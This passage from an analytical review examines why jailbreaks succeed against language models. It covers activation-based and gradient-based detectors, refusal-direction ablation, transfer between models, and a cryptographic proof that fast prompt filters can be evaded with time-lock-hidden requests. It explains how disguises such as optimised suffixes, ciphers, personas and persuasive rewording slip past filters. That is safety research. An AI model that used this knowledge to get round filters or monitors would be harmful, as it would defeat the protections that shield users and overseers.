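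*Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper, makes the boldest claim about activations. It studies jailbreaks found by gradient-based search, the family that includes GCG, and reports that they are highly out-of-distribution for the model, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning. It also reports that unsupervised methods can separate the two groups by their activations. Comparing prompts of similar meaning makes it less likely that the difference comes from the subject of the request. But the abstract doesn't give the models, the number of prompts or the measure of distance. The result also concerns only one family of attacks, which perplexity already detects well, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

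Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give much more detail about a detector for a wider range of attacks. It needs no examples of jailbreaks and works in three steps:

1. The researchers run 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones through the model and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
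2. For a new prompt, they rank all 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. They then note the rank of the nearest harmless one. If three harmful prompts are closer than any harmless prompt, the rank is 4. (In practice they average the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.)
3. An outlier detector, trained only on harmless prompts, flags a new prompt if its sequence of ranks through the layers is abnormal.

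The detector relies on the idea that a jailbreak resembles a harmful request in some layers and a harmless one in others. On Llama 2 7B, its average AUROC over ten kinds of attack was 0.94, and it varied little between attacks. Across four models and ten attacks, it did better than seven other defences in 31 of 40 comparisons. Since the detector was not trained on any of the attacks, this is good evidence that many jailbreaks share a recognisable pattern.

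But the detector's ranks record only whether a prompt is closer to harmful or harmless requests. They discard the absolute distances, so they don't measure unusualness in the ordinary sense. A prompt in a rare language might be far from all 1,600 reference prompts, and its rank would still be 1 if the nearest of them was harmless. The detector's success therefore suggests that attacks keep some trace of the harmful request they started from, which is different from being far from everything the model has seen.

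Even a detector that separates attacks from harmless prompts well can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. This detector caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 with its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 prompts contain 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 harmless prompts, so roughly 98% of its alarms are false.

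### Harmless prompts that look unusual

A detector that separates unusual attacks from ordinary harmless prompts may only be detecting that the attacks are unusual. To check for this, researchers can use a control set of harmless prompts that are unusual in the same way, such as computer code, encoded text or questions in rare languages.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, ran this control for encodings. They trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from a model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. On ordinary text, its AUROC was 0.985. They then encoded the prompts in Base64 or with one of two simple letter-substitution ciphers:

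| Prompts encoded | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Harmful only | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Harmful and harmless | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The second row shows that the classifier was recognising the encoding, so the first row is not evidence that it can recognise harmful requests in encoded text. A statistic based only on the mix of characters, with no language model, separated encoded harmful prompts from plain harmless ones almost perfectly. A filter based on either method would block harmless encoded text too.

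Alarming words can cause a similar problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested several detectors on harmless prompts that mention crime or violence, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 5% on ordinary harmless prompts to 32% on these, and another's from 4% to 55%. Their own detector flagged only 2%, but a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were of this kind.

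Realistic conversations can be even harder to tell from attacks. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, adapted GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, to conversations with several turns. GradSafe adds a compliant reply such as "Sure" to a prompt $x$ and calculates the gradient of the loss on that reply, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make the reply more probable. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients in similar directions, so the score is

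$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{``Sure''} \mid x),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big),$$

where $\theta$ is a selected group of parameters and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient for a few known harmful requests. For a conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored the user's messages one at a time or in short runs, and kept the highest score.

Using Llama 3.1 8B, this method separated 537 jailbreak conversations written by people from 183 harmless ones written by another language model, with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, replaced the model-written ones. The threshold chosen on the model-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

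The attacks were the same in both tests, so the drop came entirely from the choice of harmless conversations. The artificial ones were polished chats about topics like cooking and travel, and most had only two user messages. When a detector keeps the highest score in a conversation, length alone can greatly increase false alarms. If each harmless message independently has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a conversation with two messages has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, and one with ten has about a 40% chance. WildChat also contains some genuine jailbreaks, so a few of the alarms may have been correct, but these can't plausibly explain most of the 90%.

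### Telling successful attacks from failed ones

A measure can separate attacks from harmless prompts without predicting which attacks succeed. If 100 attacks all have perplexities above 1,000 and 100 harmless prompts all have perplexities below 100, perplexity separates the two groups perfectly. But if 30 of the attacks succeed and their perplexities are distributed like those of the 70 that fail, perplexity can't predict which attacks succeed.

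Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test as a side comparison. They sent 350 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, to Llama 3.1 8B, and 133 drew harmful answers. Perplexity separated these from the prompts that failed no better than chance (AUROC 0.487). But WildJailbreak's prompts are natural phrasings, so their perplexities probably vary much less than they would in a set that included optimised suffixes. The result therefore doesn't show that perplexity would fail to predict success across all kinds of attack.

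Their main experiment tested the harmfulness classifier. They put each of 100 harmful requests inside a jailbreak text, which raised the share that Llama answered harmfully from 5% to 27%. The classifier tended to give the 27 successful attacks lower scores than the 73 failures. Its AUROC was 0.220, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure only 22% of the time. At a threshold that flagged about 6% of harmless prompts, the classifier caught 42.5% of the failed attacks and 14.8% of the successful ones.

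A simple explanation is that the model also has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, so a disguise that hides the request from the classifier often hides it from the model too. Luo and colleagues treat the cause as an open question. There were few successes, and a stricter judge counted only 14, though the AUROC under that judge was again 0.220. The classifier did no better at predicting success with stronger attacks. It again ranked successful GCG attacks below failed ones, and it was close to chance on attacks that fill the prompt with many examples.

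Sheta and colleagues found something similar in conversations produced by an automated attack that approaches a harmful subject gradually. They kept the 149 conversations in which the attack succeeded. A detector that scored one message at a time could not distinguish these from real harmless chats (AUROC 0.50). Another 51 runs had crashed, leaving only the original harmful request on file. Including those requests would have raised the AUROC to 0.59, because the detector responds to blunt requests, which successful attacks of this kind avoid.

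Success also depends as much on the model as on the prompt. With no defence in place, Pratap and colleagues' 100 jailbreaks succeeded 56 times on IBM's Granite 4.1 and 24 times on Microsoft's Phi-4, but never on the other four models. A prompt has one perplexity under a given reference model, so perplexity can't explain why the same prompt works on one model and fails on another. How unusual the prompt is relative to each model's safety tuning might explain the difference, but none of these detectors measures that.

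### Whether unusualness causes success

Even if a measure of unusualness predicted which attacks succeed, it would not show that unusualness causes the success. GCG does not select for readable tokens, so a longer search might produce suffixes that are both stranger and more effective, even if the strangeness does not help the attack. To test for causation, researchers have to make prompts more unusual without choosing the changes for their effect on the model.

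A defence called SmoothLLM does this. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly swaps some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Pratap and colleagues applied it to their fluent jailbreaks with 10% of the characters changed, which should make the text much stranger but leave most of it readable. The success rate rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 and fell from 56% to 49% on Granite, while the average over six models rose from 13.3% to 15.2%. Only the rise on Phi-4 was statistically significant, and they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Taking the majority of ten responses may also have changed the rates. Still, if strangeness made jailbreaks much more likely to succeed, we would expect a larger and more consistent effect.

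Translating a request into a language with little text online is another way to make it unusual. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested such translations on open models as one of eight attacks. The average success rate was 96.0% when they judged responses by keyword matching, which typically looks for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when they used a stricter language model judge. Most of the responses apparently contained no standard refusal but didn't give harmful help either. Some may have been refusals phrased in ways the keyword list missed, and others may have been confused or useless.

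*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on a set of filters for Claude, gives preliminary evidence of a related effect in an appendix. The test prompts furthest from the filters' training data were more likely to include jailbreaks that made the model's answers worse. This fits the trade-off we saw with Base64, where a disguise helps the attacker only if the model can still understand the request.

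Unusualness alone is a poor explanation for why adversarial prompts succeed. Some unusual changes help an attacker, but others do nothing or stop the model from giving a useful answer. In Biroli's experiments, versions of a request with equal amounts of noise had very different success rates. A cleaner test would compare GCG suffixes with random strings of the same length and perplexity. If the random strings rarely worked, that would show that the choice of tokens matters far more than how improbable they are.

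### A theorem about filters

A better measure might still separate every attack from ordinary prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this is impossible in general for filters much faster than the model they protect. The theorem relies on an assumption from cryptography and, in informal terms, has this form:

- for every generator $G$ of innocent prompts that is varied enough,
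- there exist a generator $G'$ of adversarial prompts, about as fast as $G$, and a model $M'$ that can be made to give harmful answers by prompts from $G'$,
- such that every filter $F$ that runs much faster than $M'$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{x \sim G'}[F(x) = \text{block}] \approx \Pr_{x \sim G}[F(x) = \text{block}].$$

A fast filter that lets through 99% of the innocent prompts must therefore let through about 99% of the adversarial ones. The same $G'$ and $M'$ defeat every fast filter, including filters designed with knowledge of the attack. But the proof constructs the model $M'$, and the theorem does not show that every model has such prompts.

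The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a long time to solve but is quick to create along with its answer. To make one, choose two large primes $p$ and $q$, and let $n = pq$. The puzzle is to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

for a given $r$. Without knowing the primes, the only known way is to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last. Whoever chose the primes can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. For a tiny example, let $p = 3$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Since $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, the answer is $2^4 = 16$. Squaring ten times gives 16 as well. Real puzzles use numbers so large that the difference in time is enormous.

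The adversarial generator $G'$ encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A language model needs random bits to choose its words, so $G'$ runs the innocent generator with these bits instead. For example, if "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely as the next word, a 0 might select "tea" and a 1 "coffee". The result reads like an innocent prompt. The model $M'$ recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A fast filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the hidden message from random bits.

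These prompts complicate the descriptive claim that attacks change the distribution of prompts. The two distributions differ, since a filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzles and find the messages. But no fast test, including perplexity and any quick classifier that sees only the prompt, can detect the difference. An attack could therefore be a distribution shift in the mathematical sense without any practical detector being able to identify it.

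The theorem is much weaker evidence about the models people use now. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, since it has to search its prompts for hidden messages and do a long calculation to read them. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce this behaviour. But a dishonest developer could add the procedure to an existing model, which would still behave normally on other prompts. The theorem is therefore most relevant to someone who wants to make an untrusted model safe by filtering its prompts.

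The paper also includes versions in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model publishes a key that anyone can use. These versions rule out even filters slower than the model, as long as the filters can't break the encryption. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. I think the theorems show only that no fast filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. A filter could still work well for a particular model, but the evidence for that would have to come from facts about that model.

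## What happens inside the model, and what transfer shows

A jailbreak may work because the model fails to detect that the request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and complies anyway. The simplest distribution-shift account predicts the first, because an unfamiliar prompt doesn't activate whatever the model uses to detect harm. Competing objectives should produce the second. Researchers can look for the difference in the model's activations.

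Evidence that a model detected the harm in a request counts against only the version of the distribution-shift account in which detection fails. Pretraining might enable a model to detect harm in a Base64 request even though safety tuning linked refusal only to harm in plain English. If the model then complied, the failure would still be mismatched generalization.

### The refusal direction

We can treat a model's activations at each layer as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to concepts. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, explain how Arditi and colleagues (2024) found one for refusal. They took the average activation $h$ for harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

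$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h(x)]$$

Adding $r$ to the activations for a harmless prompt makes the model refuse it. To stop the model refusing a harmful prompt, one removes the part of $h$ that lies along $r$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

In two dimensions, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. When Coalson and Hong removed the direction from four models, the attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts rose sharply.

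They also tested six kinds of jailbreak, including optimised suffixes and prompts that a program refines through trial and error. All six reduced the activation of the refusal direction, by up to 83%, so very different attacks have a similar effect inside the model. But saying that this activation is low is close to saying that the model didn't refuse, so the result does little to explain why the attacks work.

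### Harm without refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can also represent harmfulness separately from refusal. The paper compares activations at the end of the user's message with those at the end of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after it. At the end of the message, activations for harmful prompts that the model wrongly answered resembled those for harmful prompts that it refused. At the end of the formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless prompts that it answered. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern.

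Without the formatting tokens, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and the rates for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B fell by 15 to 17 points.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects by giving models harmless instructions and asking whether each instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is good evidence that the directions differ, although "No" resembles a refusal, so pushing along the refusal direction might favour that word regardless of how the model represents harm.

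They then built a detector that checks whether a prompt's activations at the end of the message are closer to those of harmful or harmless prompts. Its accuracy on successful jailbreaks shows how often the model still registered harm when it complied:

| Type of successful jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Prompt template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
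| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |

Optimised suffixes are the strangest text of the three, but they almost never hid the harm, while fluent persuasive rewording hid it much more often. We would expect roughly the reverse if strangeness prevented the model from recognising harm. Persuasion can also change what a request means, as a change of tense can, so some of the harmless readings may have been reasonable. The percentages also depend on the detector's threshold, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold may differ from the one they used.

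In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful compliance. The models began to answer harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. A model can therefore lose the connection between harm and refusal and still recognise harm. A jailbreak might break the same connection through a conflict between objectives, or safety tuning might never have extended the connection to that kind of prompt.

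### Do different attacks share a mechanism?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a shared mechanism using 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful prompts and seven models. For each attack $j$, they calculated a jailbreak vector, which is the average change in activations when they applied the attack $T_j$ to a request:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h(T_j(x)) - h(x)\big]$$

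The set $D$ contained 282 requests. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, vectors for different attacks had an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66. (A value of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.) As a check, the researchers included vectors for happiness and for translation into Italian, which hadn't worked as an attack. These were much less similar to the rest.

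They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. On the same four models, the average success rate fell from 100% to 14% or less for every vector, and often to zero. Subtracting random vectors of the same length only lowered it to between 57% and 71%. Even subtracting the vector derived from GCG's gibberish suffixes stopped attacks written in ordinary English.

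This could happen even if the attacks have different causes. If every jailbreak vector partly reverses the refusal direction, subtracting any of them pushes the model towards refusal, however the original attack worked. Ball and colleagues tested a related idea by removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors before subtracting them. The jailbreak success rate after subtraction rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B and from 0% to 58% on Llama 2 13B, but only from 5% to 7% on MPT 7B. They conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central shared mechanism in most of the models, but not the only one.

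Zhao and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this direction represents harmfulness. Their results suggest that the model mainly represents refusal at the last token of the whole input, and they list an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' study among those that read activations there. Lower "harmfulness" might just mean that the model is about to comply. Ball and colleagues partly address this concern with a version that averages over all the tokens in the prompt, which showed the same pattern, but more weakly on most models. They also found no clear relationship between how much an attack reduced harmfulness and how often it succeeded.

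The study excluded Base64 and ROT13 attacks, so its results don't show that the best-known examples of mismatched generalization share a mechanism with role-play or suffix attacks.

### Why probes fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and reported 10,800 attempts in total, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. For each of five models, they trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes used only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

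When the training and test data included the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe, and was often close to chance. The probes did best on Ministral 8B, which has no explicit safety tuning. Kirch and colleagues infer that different methods exploit different features of prompts, and they say this challenges earlier claims of a universal mechanism.

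The two studies mostly measure different things. Ball and colleagues compare a request with its jailbroken version and find that different attacks cause similar average changes. Kirch and colleagues compare successful attempts with failed ones and find that what distinguishes them under some attack methods doesn't do so under others.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose attack A changes the activations by $(5, 3, 0)$ on average and attack B by $(5, 0, 3)$, where the first number measures movement away from refusal. Their cosine similarity is $25/34$, or about 0.74, and subtracting either vector would largely undo the other attack's effect on refusal. But if variation in the second number determines which attempts succeed with A, and variation in the third determines which succeed with B, a probe trained to predict success for one attack would be useless for the other.

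Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold. If a held-out method succeeds much more often than the methods in the training data, a probe could rank that method's attempts correctly and still misclassify many of them. AUROC would better measure whether the probe had learned something general. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't find.

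The probes did find features that affect behaviour. Altering activations with one type of probe raised average compliance with plain harmful requests across the five models from 21% to 41%, and the opposite change cut it to about 5%. Different attacks may therefore produce different features that weaken the same refusal mechanism. This fits both the distribution-shift and competing-objectives accounts, because neither predicts how many ways the same failure can arise.

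### Stronger refusals without new kinds of prompt

If one direction controls refusal, an attack only has to suppress that direction. Coalson and Hong call such a mechanism "fail-open", because when part of it fails, the model complies. They propose training models to have several independent refusal directions. Their method repeatedly finds a refusal direction, blocks it along with any found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them.

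The resulting models had an average attack success rate of 1.6% across six attacks, at least 90% lower than that of the original models. They still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average. The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests on varied topics, but apparently no examples of the six attacks. If so, a developer can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks without training it on the kinds of prompt attackers use, and whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on more than gaps in prompt coverage.

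A defender of the distribution-shift account could reply that blocking a direction creates activations like those that jailbreaks cause, so the training covers the shifted inputs internally. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, as does counting partial answers as a source of shift.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, offer a theory of how safety tuning separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the first place. They define an aligned distribution $\mathcal{D}^+$, which in their preferred kind of data pairs harmful prompts with refusals and safe prompts with helpful answers. The unaligned distribution $\mathcal{D}^-$ reverses these pairings. For KTO, a common method of preference tuning, they prove that the lowest possible loss is

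$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta^*) = 1 - \text{TV}(\mathcal{D}^+, \mathcal{D}^-),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so KTO can reach a loss of zero only when the two are completely distinct. Haldar and colleagues also prove that, for several tuning methods, a classifier built from the ideal tuned model would label every prompt correctly as safe or harmful.

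This theorem doesn't rule out jailbreaks. The ideal model depends on the ratio of $\mathcal{D}^+$ to $\mathcal{D}^-$ for each prompt and response, and the data doesn't determine that ratio for prompts with zero probability under the tuning distribution. A tuned model could therefore fail on those prompts, as the distribution-shift account proposes.

In their experiments, models whose activations for safe and harmful prompts were farther apart tended to have lower attack success rates, with a correlation of −0.44. A linear relationship of that strength accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The tests used AdvBench, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a set of plain harmful requests, so the result is probably more about ordinary refusals than jailbreaks. Among the exceptions, one version of Llama 3.2 1B had twice the separation of another but failed on 10.8% of the prompts, compared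 with 6.2% for the other.

### When jailbreaks transfer between models

A jailbreak that works on one model transfers if it also works on another. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied transfer among 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten responses, and it succeeds if at least one response scores 0.5 or higher.

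They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the nearest activations in each model. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all such neighbouring pairs in models $A$ and $B$, their similarity is

$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

If the models agreed on 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity would be $60/140$, or about 0.43.

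Angell and colleagues then used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Prediction was good for all the most similar pairs of models but varied widely among less similar ones. They report 380 pairs, counting each pair in both directions, but they averaged the two directions, so there were 190 distinct comparisons.

The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six models were that large, and three of them were versions of Llama 70B. Models from the same family are likely to share pretraining data, safety data and tuning methods. The correlation alone can't show whether the models failed on the same prompts because of similar representations or because of similar gaps in their safety data.

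### The distillation experiment

To separate these explanations, Angell and colleagues made models more similar through distillation, in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher's answers. They used three teacher-student pairs from different families and trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve each student's refusals, they added 5,120 examples of that student refusing harmful requests. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

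Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, and by between 0.10 and 0.12 for the other two pairs. In all three cases, prompts that were strong on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, both for the original set of jailbreaks and for new suffixes optimised against the student.

Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent requests, not merely because safety training fails to generalise out of distribution. They therefore recommend defences outside the model, such as separate classifiers.

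Growing overlap in safety data can't explain the increase in transfer, because the student's safety data didn't become more like the teacher's in the experiment. The experiment also makes it unlikely that jailbreaks exploit only accidental loopholes specific to each model's refusals.

But the experiment doesn't exclude distribution shift, because how well refusals generalise depends on how a model represents prompts. Suppose two models refuse any request whose activations are close to those of the plain harmful requests in their safety tuning. If both represent role play far from those requests, both will fail on it, even if their developers used different examples of refusal. Training one model on the other's harmless answers could make their representations of role play more alike, and so make their failures overlap more, even though neither model's safety data covered role play.

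Transfer also measures whether two models fail on the same prompts, but not why either one fails. The teacher and its weaknesses didn't change during the experiment, and distillation only made the student more useful for finding them.

A useful control would be to train the student on a third model's answers to the same 52,000 instructions. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, the cause would be a general effect of the training, such as a change in how easily the student can be jailbroken. If transfer rose only when the student was trained on the original teacher's answers, the evidence that similarity between the two models increases transfer would be stronger.

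### Shared flaws or shared gaps?

Chang and colleagues found nearly identical weaknesses in models from the same pretraining run, which is some evidence that representations play a role in transfer. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that activations in Llama 2 7B Chat can be used to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak will transfer to models fine-tuned from it. However, these models also inherit its safety tuning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of shared pretraining.

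Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the study by Angell and colleagues, reports that jailbreaks using personas transfer far more often than those using ciphers. Its explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. This resembles Hu and colleagues' distinction between data-specific and model-specific prompts.

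Differences in ability could produce the same result. A cipher that works on a 70-billion-parameter model may fail on one with 0.5 billion because the smaller model can't decode it. Nearly every model can follow a request to play a character, so a persona may work wherever the safety tuning didn't cover it. Comparing transfer only among models that can decode the cipher would remove this problem.

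In the past-tense experiment, adding a small share of past-tense refusals to the fine-tuning data made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more resistant to the attack, with little extra over-refusal. This suggests that, for at least this attack, the model's representations contained enough information to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones. If they hadn't, safety tuning could have fixed the failure only by causing many false refusals.

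A more direct test would take two open models that represent harmless prompts similarly and vary only the safety data used to train them. Researchers could train one to refuse plain harmful requests and the other to refuse both plain and persona-based ones, including harmless persona prompts in both training sets to limit over-refusal. If persona attacks absent from the training data still transferred between the models, that would be evidence of a flaw that ordinary safety tuning doesn't repair. If those attacks stopped working on the second model while the two models remained similar, the lack of persona examples in the first model's safety data would be the better explanation.

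## An attacker who responds to the defence

Opening an office in Lisbon changed who wrote to the company in the spam example, so Portuguese emails arrived whether or not the filter could handle them. A spammer who notices that the filter misses Portuguese spam will also send more of it, but in order to exploit the filter's mistakes.

Most jailbreaks, like a spammer's emails, come from an adaptive attacker, who chooses prompts after seeing how the model or its defence responds, keeps the ones that work and drops the rest. This complicates the claim that a shift in prompts makes the model fail. Whatever the reason for the model's failures, the prompts in circulation will often succeed and will tend to differ from the ones developers have already dealt with. Part of the shift is then a result of the model's weaknesses, so finding shift and failure together is weak evidence that the shift caused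 the failure.

Reweighting old test results is less useful when attackers respond to the defence. Importance weighting requires knowing which kinds of prompts attackers use and how often, but the mix a developer measures this month is a response to this month's model. Using that mix to choose next month's model assumes that attackers won't react to the change.

### Strategic classification and performative prediction

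Hardt and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury announces a classifier $f$. Contestant has an input $x$ and may replace it with another input before Jury classifies it. If $f(z)$ is 1 when Jury accepts $z$ and 0 when Jury rejects it, and $c(x,z)$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $z$, Contestant submits

$$x' = \arg\max_z \,\big[f(z) - c(x,z)\big].$$

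Jury wants to give $x'$ the classification that is correct for the original $x$. This fits jailbreaks well, because we judge the response to a jailbreak against the harmful request behind it. The attacker's cost includes the time spent finding a disguise and any loss of quality in the answer.

Suppose a filter scores prompts from 0 to 10 and blocks those that score 6 or more. Every undisguised harmful request scores at least 6, but attackers can disguise a request to lower its score by up to 2 points before the effort outweighs the value of the answer. Harmful requests that originally scored below 8 can then get through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 4, none of them can, but the filter also blocks harmless prompts that score between 4 and 6.

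To choose that threshold, the developer would have to know the cost to the attacker of each change. A prompt can be reworded in an enormous number of ways, and nobody has a list of their costs. Even with such a list, the calculation could be infeasible. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard for general cost functions, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

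The game also assumes that Contestant knows the classifier. A developer could keep the defence secret, but Hardt and colleagues write that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because details can leak and outsiders can learn from the classifier's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), which quotes this passage, studies the common case in which people only partly know the classifier. Attackers on chatbots are usually in this position, and they learn a little more from each refusal or answer.

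Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a broader kind of feedback, in which using a model changes the data it later receives. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge the applicant more interest, and the higher payments may make a default more likely. A distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ describes this feedback. If the developer deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, the new data follow $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the framework includes strategic classification as a special case, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that it also covers adversarial attacks.

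A model $\theta^*$ is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the distribution that $\theta^*$ itself brings about:

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

If a developer keeps retraining on recent data and the model reaches a stable point, further retraining won't change it. But a stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss after people have responded to it. To find the model that does, the developer would have to minimise $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$, where the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ changes with the model.

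Theorems about this kind of feedback often assume that a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), for instance, assumes that for some constant $\varepsilon$ and any two models,

$$\text{distance}\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

A small change to a traffic forecast plausibly causes only a small change in drivers' behaviour, but the same assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks. A small patch that stops one popular template could make nearly everyone who used it switch to another.

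### Choosing between narrow and broad training

An invented example shows why it matters whether attackers can respond to the defence. A developer faces two kinds of attack, A and B, and can train the model on A alone or on both. Training on both leaves less of the model's capacity for A, so the model resists A less well.

| Training | Failure on A | Failure on B | If 90% of attacks are A | If attackers can switch |
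|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 60% |
| A and B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the mix of attacks stays at 90% A, a model trained on A alone fails $0.9(5\%) + 0.1(60\%) = 10.5\%$ of the time, about half as often as a model trained on both. If attackers can switch, they'll all use B against the model trained on A, and it will fail 60% of the time. The model trained on both will still fail only 20% of the time.

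Real attackers differ in skill and effort. If a share $s$ of them can switch and the rest keep to the old mix, the model trained on A fails at a rate of

$$(1-s)(10.5\%) + s(60\%).$$

This exceeds 20% once $s$ is more than about 19%, so training on both is the better choice even if only a fifth of attackers adapt.

A developer who retrains on recent attacks could alternate between training on A alone and training on both A and B. After training on A alone, the developer sees many B attacks and retrains on both. Attackers then do equally well with either kind. Suppose they return, out of habit, to using A 90% of the time. On that mix, training on A alone looks better again, so the developer switches back and attackers return to B. Neither choice is performatively stable, yet training on both is clearly better once attackers have responded. One solution is to choose the training with the best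 worst-case result over a set of possible attack mixes, called an ambiguity set, instead of the training with the best result on the latest mix.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

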